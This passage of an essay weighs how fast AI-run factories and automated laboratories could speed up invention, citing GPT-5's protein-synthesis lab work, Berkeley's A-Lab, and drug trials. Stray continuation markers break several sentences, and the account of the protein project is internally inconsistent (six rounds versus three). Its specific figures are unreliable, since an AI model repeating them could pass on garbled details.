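Making more of a known product can be faster than learning to make a new one. Binder's solar system can double in weeks because engineers already know how to make solar panels. A thousand new optics factories would not help much in making EUV machines until one of them could make a mirror as good as ZEISS's. The factories could run a thousand polishing trials at once, but each trial would still take months.

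Robots would also need the unwritten skill that China hired former ASML engineers to get. They could learn some of it by watching people work and the rest by trial and error, which takes time and spoils materials. But once one robot had learned to polish a mirror, its owners could copy the skill to all the others overnight. Copying skills this way, which no human workforce can do, might remove much of the delay for every factory after the first.

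The first robot factories would also need a lot of money, and existing factories would have to make their parts. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to change the economy over decades, because companies and institutions adapt slowly and safety concerns slow its adoption in risky work. Their argument concerns practical devices in ordinary use, so it is a weaker objection to Cotra's forecast. AIs that ran their own factories would not have to wait for customers to adapt.

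### What automated laboratories have done so far

AI has already made some of the thinking in science very fast. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two AI systems used in biology, Co-Scientist and Robin, that did in hours the reading, hypothesis-making and data analysis that would normally take a team weeks or months. Biologists still have to test the hypotheses.

Laboratories in which AI also runs the experiments are better evidence. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports on a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to lower the cost of making proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of living cells. The AI model GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots made and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. Once the model had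 a computer, a web browser and the relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to bring the cost 40% below the previous best. The project's preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that the amount of protein per litre also rose by 27%.

The project replaced a long series of small experiments with a few very large rounds, as the case for skipping steps would predict. But three rounds took two months, or about three weeks each, even though researchers can measure the result of such a reaction the same day. The reactions probably didn't take most of that time. People still had to improve the procedures and handle the chemicals. OpenAI tested the method on only one protein.

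The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes new solid materials by mixing powders, baking them and examining the products with X-rays. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that it runs experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, so even some physical work can be sped up greatly. Suppose that, in the 20-year example, six of the eight years of trials were spent making and measuring samples and the other two on life tests. If making and measuring went 100 times faster and thinking were instant, the whole invention would take 2.06 years instead of 20.

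The A-Lab also shows that a fast laboratory can produce doubtful results. In 2023 it reported dozens of new materials, but outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. The journal later published a correction. The robots also can't always recover when a rack jams or a sample spills at night, so the system alerts a graduate student.

Other laboratories are automating more of the physical work. AZoRobotics' *AI-Powered Robotic Laboratory Paves the Way for Discovering Next-Generation Heat-Resistant Coatings* (2026) describes one that weighs and mixes ingredients, heats them in a furnace and takes out the samples. Making samples faster should help engineers find coatings to test, but they will still need to know how long each one lasts in a hot engine. Sina's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026) reports on a Toronto team whose AI built a virtual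 copy of a laboratory and then completed a real chemistry experiment. If AI can set up laboratories as well as run them, setup will no longer have to wait for people.

Medicine has some of the slowest tests. Insilico Medicine used AI to help find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but the drug still has to go through clinical trials. Paperwork and recruitment take up some of the time in a trial, and AI and more willing regulators could shorten both. But the disease usually worsens over months or years, so doctors have to follow patients long enough to see whether the drug slows it.
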